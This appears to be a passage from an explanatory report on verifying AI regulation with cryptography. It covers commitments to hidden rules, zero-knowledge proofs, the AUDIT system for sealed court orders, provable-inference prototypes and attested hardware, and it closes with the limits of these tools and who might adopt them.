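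The study covered 16 companies. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was slightly above half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero may mean only that a company discloses little, as with the earlier scores for 12 companies' safety frameworks. An auditor could check whether that is the reason by inspecting the systems. A high score is not strong evidence of safety either, because some indicators are very easy to satisfy, such as whether a company "advances AI safety research".

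The study's advantage is that anyone can repeat it. A company that disagrees with its score can point to a document the researchers missed, and readers can judge whether an indicator was fair. The Midas Project also needed only public documents to notice that OpenAI had not published an assessment of loss of control. It could not find out whether OpenAI had made one privately, but an auditor with access to the company's records could probably do so in a day.

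## Cryptographic proof of compliance with a hidden rule

Auditors, judges and inspectors have to read a secret rule to check compliance with it, and the public has to trust their findings. Cryptography can replace part of that trust. A regulator can commit to a hidden rule so that any later change to the text would be detectable, and it can prove that a decision follows from the rule without showing the rule to anyone.

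### Fixing a hidden threshold

Suppose the regulator sets T, the highest score on test D at which a developer may release a model without safeguards S, at 62.5. It wants to keep T secret but prove in a year that T was 62.5 all along. It can use a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a code of 256 bits, or 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, changing one digit gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. If the regulator hashes a text that states T, publishes the code today and publishes the text next year, anyone can hash the text and check that the codes match.

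This simple version does not keep T secret. If T lies between 0 and 100 in steps of 0.1, it has only 1,001 possible values. Someone who knew or guessed the rest of the wording could hash every version on a laptop in a fraction of a second and see which one matched.

The regulator can prevent this by adding a long random value r to the text before hashing it:

C = SHA-256(rule text, r)

A 256-bit r has 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77, which is too many to guess. The published code C is a cryptographic commitment. To open it, the regulator publishes both the text and r. Until then, the regulator must keep r secret, because anyone who learned it would again need only 1,001 guesses.

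A regulator could still cheat by publishing 1,001 commitments, one for each possible threshold, and later opening whichever suited it. A dated public list with a single entry for the rule in force would prevent this.

Commitments are useful even without further cryptography. Security researchers sometimes publish the hash of a report on an unpatched software flaw so they can later prove when they found it. The White House could have published a commitment to its seven-page testing framework on 31 July 2026. If it ever released the text, readers could check that officials had not rewritten it since.

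### Proving a decision without showing the rule

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. The usual illustration involves two balls, one red and one green but otherwise identical. Bob, who is colour-blind, doubts that they differ. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and asks Alice whether he did. If the balls were the same colour, Alice could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers Bob is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

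Proofs about calculations also rely on random challenges. Software turns the calculation into a long list of small equations about hidden numbers, and the prover commits to those numbers. The checker then tests random combinations of the equations. If even one equation is false, almost every combination fails. Instead of waiting for the checker's challenges, the prover can derive them from a hash of its own commitments. It cannot control the hash's output, so the proof can be a file that anyone can check at any time. Cryptographers call a short proof of this kind a zk-SNARK.

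For the example rule, the process could work like this:

1. Before any testing, the regulator publishes a commitment to T.
2. The testers run D on a model, publish a signed commitment to its score, and give the developer what it needs to check that entry.
3. The regulator announces that the developer may release the model without S. It attaches a proof that it knows a threshold and a score that match the two commitments, and that the score is no higher than the threshold.
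4. Anyone can run a public program that checks the proof against the commitments.

If the model had scored 63.1, the regulator could not have produced a valid proof. The public learns neither T nor the score. But cryptography cannot stop developers from narrowing T down from a series of verdicts, because each verdict reveals information about T.

The rule also has to be one that a computer can evaluate. A computer can easily compare two numbers, but whether S is in place usually depends on what a person finds, so the proof would have to take an inspector's signed statement as an input. Nobody could write equations for the "holistic judgment" OpenAI uses to make its final decisions.

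### Goldwasser and Park's proposal for secret laws

*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) applies these tools to secret American surveillance law. Shafi Goldwasser helped invent zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s. The parties in the paper are the surveillance court, an agency that must follow the court's secret rulings, and the public.

The agency posts a commitment to each record on a blockchain, a shared list that many computers copy and that people can add to but not alter. It then posts a zk-SNARK showing that the hidden record complies with the hidden rule. The scheme offers five guarantees:

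- nobody can back-date a record;
- the records stay private even from someone with unlimited computing power;
- the public can audit secret data against secret laws;
- an agency must account for records it deletes;
- the proofs stay short.

Unlimited privacy matters for secrets that last decades, because an adversary could save today's commitments and attack them later with a much better computer. But if only one text fitted a commitment, a computer with unlimited power could find it by trying every text. Unlimited privacy therefore requires that many texts fit, so an agency with such a computer could open the commitment to a different rule from the one it began with.

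Goldwasser and Park also describe a variant in which an agency pays fees that depend on what its hidden records contain. For example, it could pay a penalty for breaking a regulation without publishing what it had done. They designed the full version of their scheme to run on the Ethereum blockchain and a simpler version, with weaker guarantees, to run on Bitcoin.

### AUDIT and the sealed court orders

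A year later, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) built and timed AUDIT, a system for ordinary criminal investigations, in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*. American judges often seal the orders that make technology companies hand over a user's data, and forbid the companies to tell the user. The seals are supposed to be temporary, but courts forget about them, and people cannot ask for records they don't know exist. Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement agencies in 2016. Judge Stephen Smith, who handled such requests, had proposed that every sealed order have a public cover sheet.

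Under AUDIT, the judge posts a commitment to the order on a public ledger, along with the date the seal expires. The law enforcement agency posts a commitment to its request and a proof that the request matches the order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. A Brooklyn prosecutor forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest before being arrested in 2016. With AUDIT, a company that received one of those orders could have checked the ledger and found no entry from the judge.

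A cryptographic commitment fixes the text of a request but does not force anyone to open it, so MIT News overstated the guarantee when it described a commitment as an "iron-clad promise" to make the request public later. Frankle and colleagues expect that agencies may never open some of their commitments. The public does learn that a document exists and when to ask for it.

The agency can adjust how much each proof reveals. It can prove only that it knows what its own commitment contains, or it can prove that the email address in its request matches the one in a particular order. Identifying the order may reveal which judge approved the surveillance and when, and in a quiet district this could alert a criminal gang. The agency can instead prove that the address matches one of, say, 1,000 recent orders, without revealing which one.

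AUDIT also lets courts calculate national statistics without pooling their files. Each judge splits a number into 12 random-looking shares that add up to it, and sends one share to each of 12 regional appeals courts. With only three appeals courts, a judge who had issued seven orders might send 412, −530 and 125. Each appeals court adds up the shares from all the judges, and the courts then combine their totals. The random parts cancel out, which leaves the number of orders nationwide. Nobody can work out one judge's figure as long as at least one appeals court keeps its shares private.

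Frankle and colleagues measured these times on one computer with 16 processor cores, using invented data for the statistics:

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Total for 300 judges who all compute it together | Nearly 8 minutes |
| Total for 1,000 judges through 12 appeals courts, once the shares have arrived | Under 20 seconds |
| Making one proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking a proof that points to one order | A few milliseconds |
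| Checking a proof that hides the order among 1,000 | About a third of a second |

Counting how many judges issued more than ten orders for Google's data takes much longer than adding up a total, and the largest tests of this kind took tens of minutes. That delay hardly matters for statistics published once or twice a year.

The proofs in AUDIT depend on a one-time setup with random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several reputable institutions do the setup together, so that one honest participant is enough to prevent forgery. Newer hash-based systems avoid the problem.

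AUDIT hides the cases but assumes the rules are public, while Goldwasser and Park's scheme hides both. A regulator with a secret T would need a scheme like theirs, but it could also use AUDIT's secret sharing to publish how many models had failed without identifying their developers.

### Checking one's own case

*Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article by Joshua Kroll and six co-authors, argues that publishing a program's source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability when computers make decisions about individuals. An agency can publish one program and run another, and even an expert may not be able to tell from the code how the program will behave.

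"Accountable Algorithms" proposes that decision-makers prove procedural regularity, meaning that they fixed a rule in advance and applied it consistently. The decision-maker makes a cryptographic commitment to the rule, then to the inputs and outcome of each case, and proves that the outcome follows from the rule and the inputs. People can see their own inputs and correct a mistake without learning the rule or anyone else's data.

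In 2011 the State Department annulled the results of the American visa lottery because a programming error meant that about 90 per cent of the winners came from the first two days of applications. Publishing the code would not have shown applicants that the draw was fair, because a program that draws at random gives a different result each time. The department could instead commit to its random numbers before the draw and let people check afterwards that it had used them.

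This approach would help AI developers that have each received a private copy of a rule but cannot tell whether officials waived it for a rival. If officials had to attach a proof to every decision, and every proof used the same commitment to T, they could not disguise a waiver as an ordinary pass.

### Proving how an AI model answered

To prove a model's score on D, a developer can publish a commitment to the model's weights and then prove that those weights produced particular answers. This is difficult because the proof has to cover every calculation the model does, and a large model does billions for each token (a word or part of a word). noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that reported a proving time of 150 seconds per token, on one processor core, for a model with 8 billion weights. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) judged the overhead orders of magnitude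 too high for commercial use with frontier models.

That judgement was soon out of date. On 2 November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic staff built with outside cryptographers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for the same 400-billion-weight model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds for the same number of tokens, but it still uses 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

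Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the developer makes the commitment once, in about 39 minutes, and that it covers roughly 16 million requests. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds and does not require the weights. The team also used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, to prove that the protocol is sound. But the team does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running program match, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

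Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a rival system that proves more about each reply. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the model's top choice for the next token. That would suit a multiple-choice test in which the model answers without first writing out its reasoning. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices between possible words and the point where the reply stops. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends it for open models.

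*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what a regulator would need. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the questions, and then proves the score, so the developer can't train the model on the questions. This matters because *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that a score validly proven on a test set the developer already knew may not hold on fresh data, and that six of nine published schemes were at least partly vulnerable.

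| System | Model size | Proving time | Hides the weights | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLMPoT | 1.1–1.5 billion weights | 41–59 seconds for 512 tokens | Yes, by design | Times cover the main components, not a complete proof |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | Yes, by design | The same |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip | Yes | Handles 1,024 tokens at a time |
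| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one chip | No | Large proofs, about 135 megabytes each |

Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds on one chip and costs about 6.4 cents. If D has 300 questions and each fills 4,096 tokens with its answer, proving all the answers would take about 7.7 hours and cost $19.20. That is negligible beside the $300,000 or more that even a limited human audit may cost. Proofs for a frontier model would probably cost more. A hacking test in which a model works for hours with other software would produce a much longer record than these systems have handled, and a proof about the model would not show what the other software did.

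The model used in the proof may also differ slightly from the ordinary one, because proof systems need exact whole numbers and AI models normally run on rounded decimals. Sable's whole-number version of its 32-billion-weight model picked the same top token as the original at only 86.3 per cent of positions in one set of texts. On two standard benchmarks, though, whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. A developer could avoid the mismatch by giving customers the whole-number version too.

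Secret questions are a bigger problem for zkLLMPoT. The auditor has to give the developer the questions in readable form, so each question can be used in only one test. If D is about growing dangerous viruses, the auditor would have to write a new set for every model and trust the developer's staff with each one.

### Hardware that identifies the model

Secure hardware takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that some chips can run software in a protected area and sign a certificate of exactly which code is running there, a process called attestation. An auditor compares the certificate with the published fingerprint of the code, and public logs can preserve the certificates for later checks.

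A certificate could also include a hash of the model's weights. If the machines that ran D and the machines that serve customers all reported the same hash, an auditor would have good evidence that the tested model was the one in use. The machines run the model normally, without anything like FlashProve's 70-fold overhead.

However, the auditor has to trust the chip maker and anyone who can physically tamper with the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors. An attacker with those keys can forge certificates. This is a serious weakness when the developer being checked owns the machines, so inspectors may also have to guard or examine the hardware.

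### What a valid proof leaves open

| Question | What cryptography can show | Who or what has to do the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Did the rule change? | That it did not, if the commitment came before the decisions | Nobody |
| Did officials apply the same rule to everyone? | That they did, in every decision on the ledger | Nobody |
| Is the rule wise? | Nothing | A reviewer who can read it |
| Are the inputs true? | That a committed model gave certain answers | Auditors who check the answer key and whether the model underperformed |
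| Is the tested model the one in use? | That it is, for replies that carry a proof | Attested hardware and spot checks |
| Did officials log every decision? | Nothing | Developers, inspectors and whistleblowers |

If the regulator set the threshold T at 99, nearly every model would pass and every proof would be valid. A ledger of valid proofs might make the rule look stricter than it is.

Proofs about a model's replies also don't cover computers the developer hasn't declared. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, points out that accounting for undeclared computation takes separate measures beyond proofs of what declared machines are doing. A developer could supply a proof for every reply from its public chatbot while its staff used a more dangerous model internally.

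Frankle and colleagues concede that AUDIT cannot catch an agency and a company that agree to post nothing to the ledger. A regulator and a developer it favoured could do the same. But the release of an AI model is easier to notice than a wiretap. If the law required a ledger entry for every release, anyone could check whether a new model had one. This would not work for models that a company uses only internally.

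### Who would use it

The people who would have to run these schemes already have the secrecy they want. An agency that commits to a rule can no longer change it quietly, and outsiders cannot commit on its behalf. Carboni (2018), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, a mailing-list post named after Goldwasser and Park's paper, objected more bluntly that the proposal did not account for how reality works. He thought it silly to pay people to store encrypted secrets on a blockchain when volunteers were already storing WikiLeaks' encrypted files for free.

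The point about storage is minor, because an agency can publish its commitments on any list that others copy. The complaint about reality is harder to dismiss, because no American court is known to have adopted AUDIT, even though it addressed a problem that a serving judge had described and its running times were practical in 2018.

AI developers have more reason to use these tools because customers want to know that they are getting the model they paid for. noze reports that a company called Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 for zero-knowledge proofs of AI replies, and that its early version could handle only 16,000 tokens at a time. None of the four vendors that *Beyond Training* examined sold such proofs. Anthropic described FlashProve as "intermediate progress".

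Attested hardware has spread further. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, which uses such hardware to keep customers' prompts confidential, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had published papers on the idea. Smaller providers already sell it, but they handle at most 0.5 per cent of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through the routing service OpenRouter each day. These companies adopted the technology to protect their customers' privacy. A regulator that wanted to know which model they were running would still need access to the certificates.

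Legislators could start with plain cryptographic commitments, which need neither special chips nor new research. California, for example, could require a developer that redacts its safety framework to publish a commitment to the full text on the same day. The Attorney General could check years later that the company had handed over the original. The developer already has to keep that text, so it would only have to hash one file with a random value and keep that value safe.
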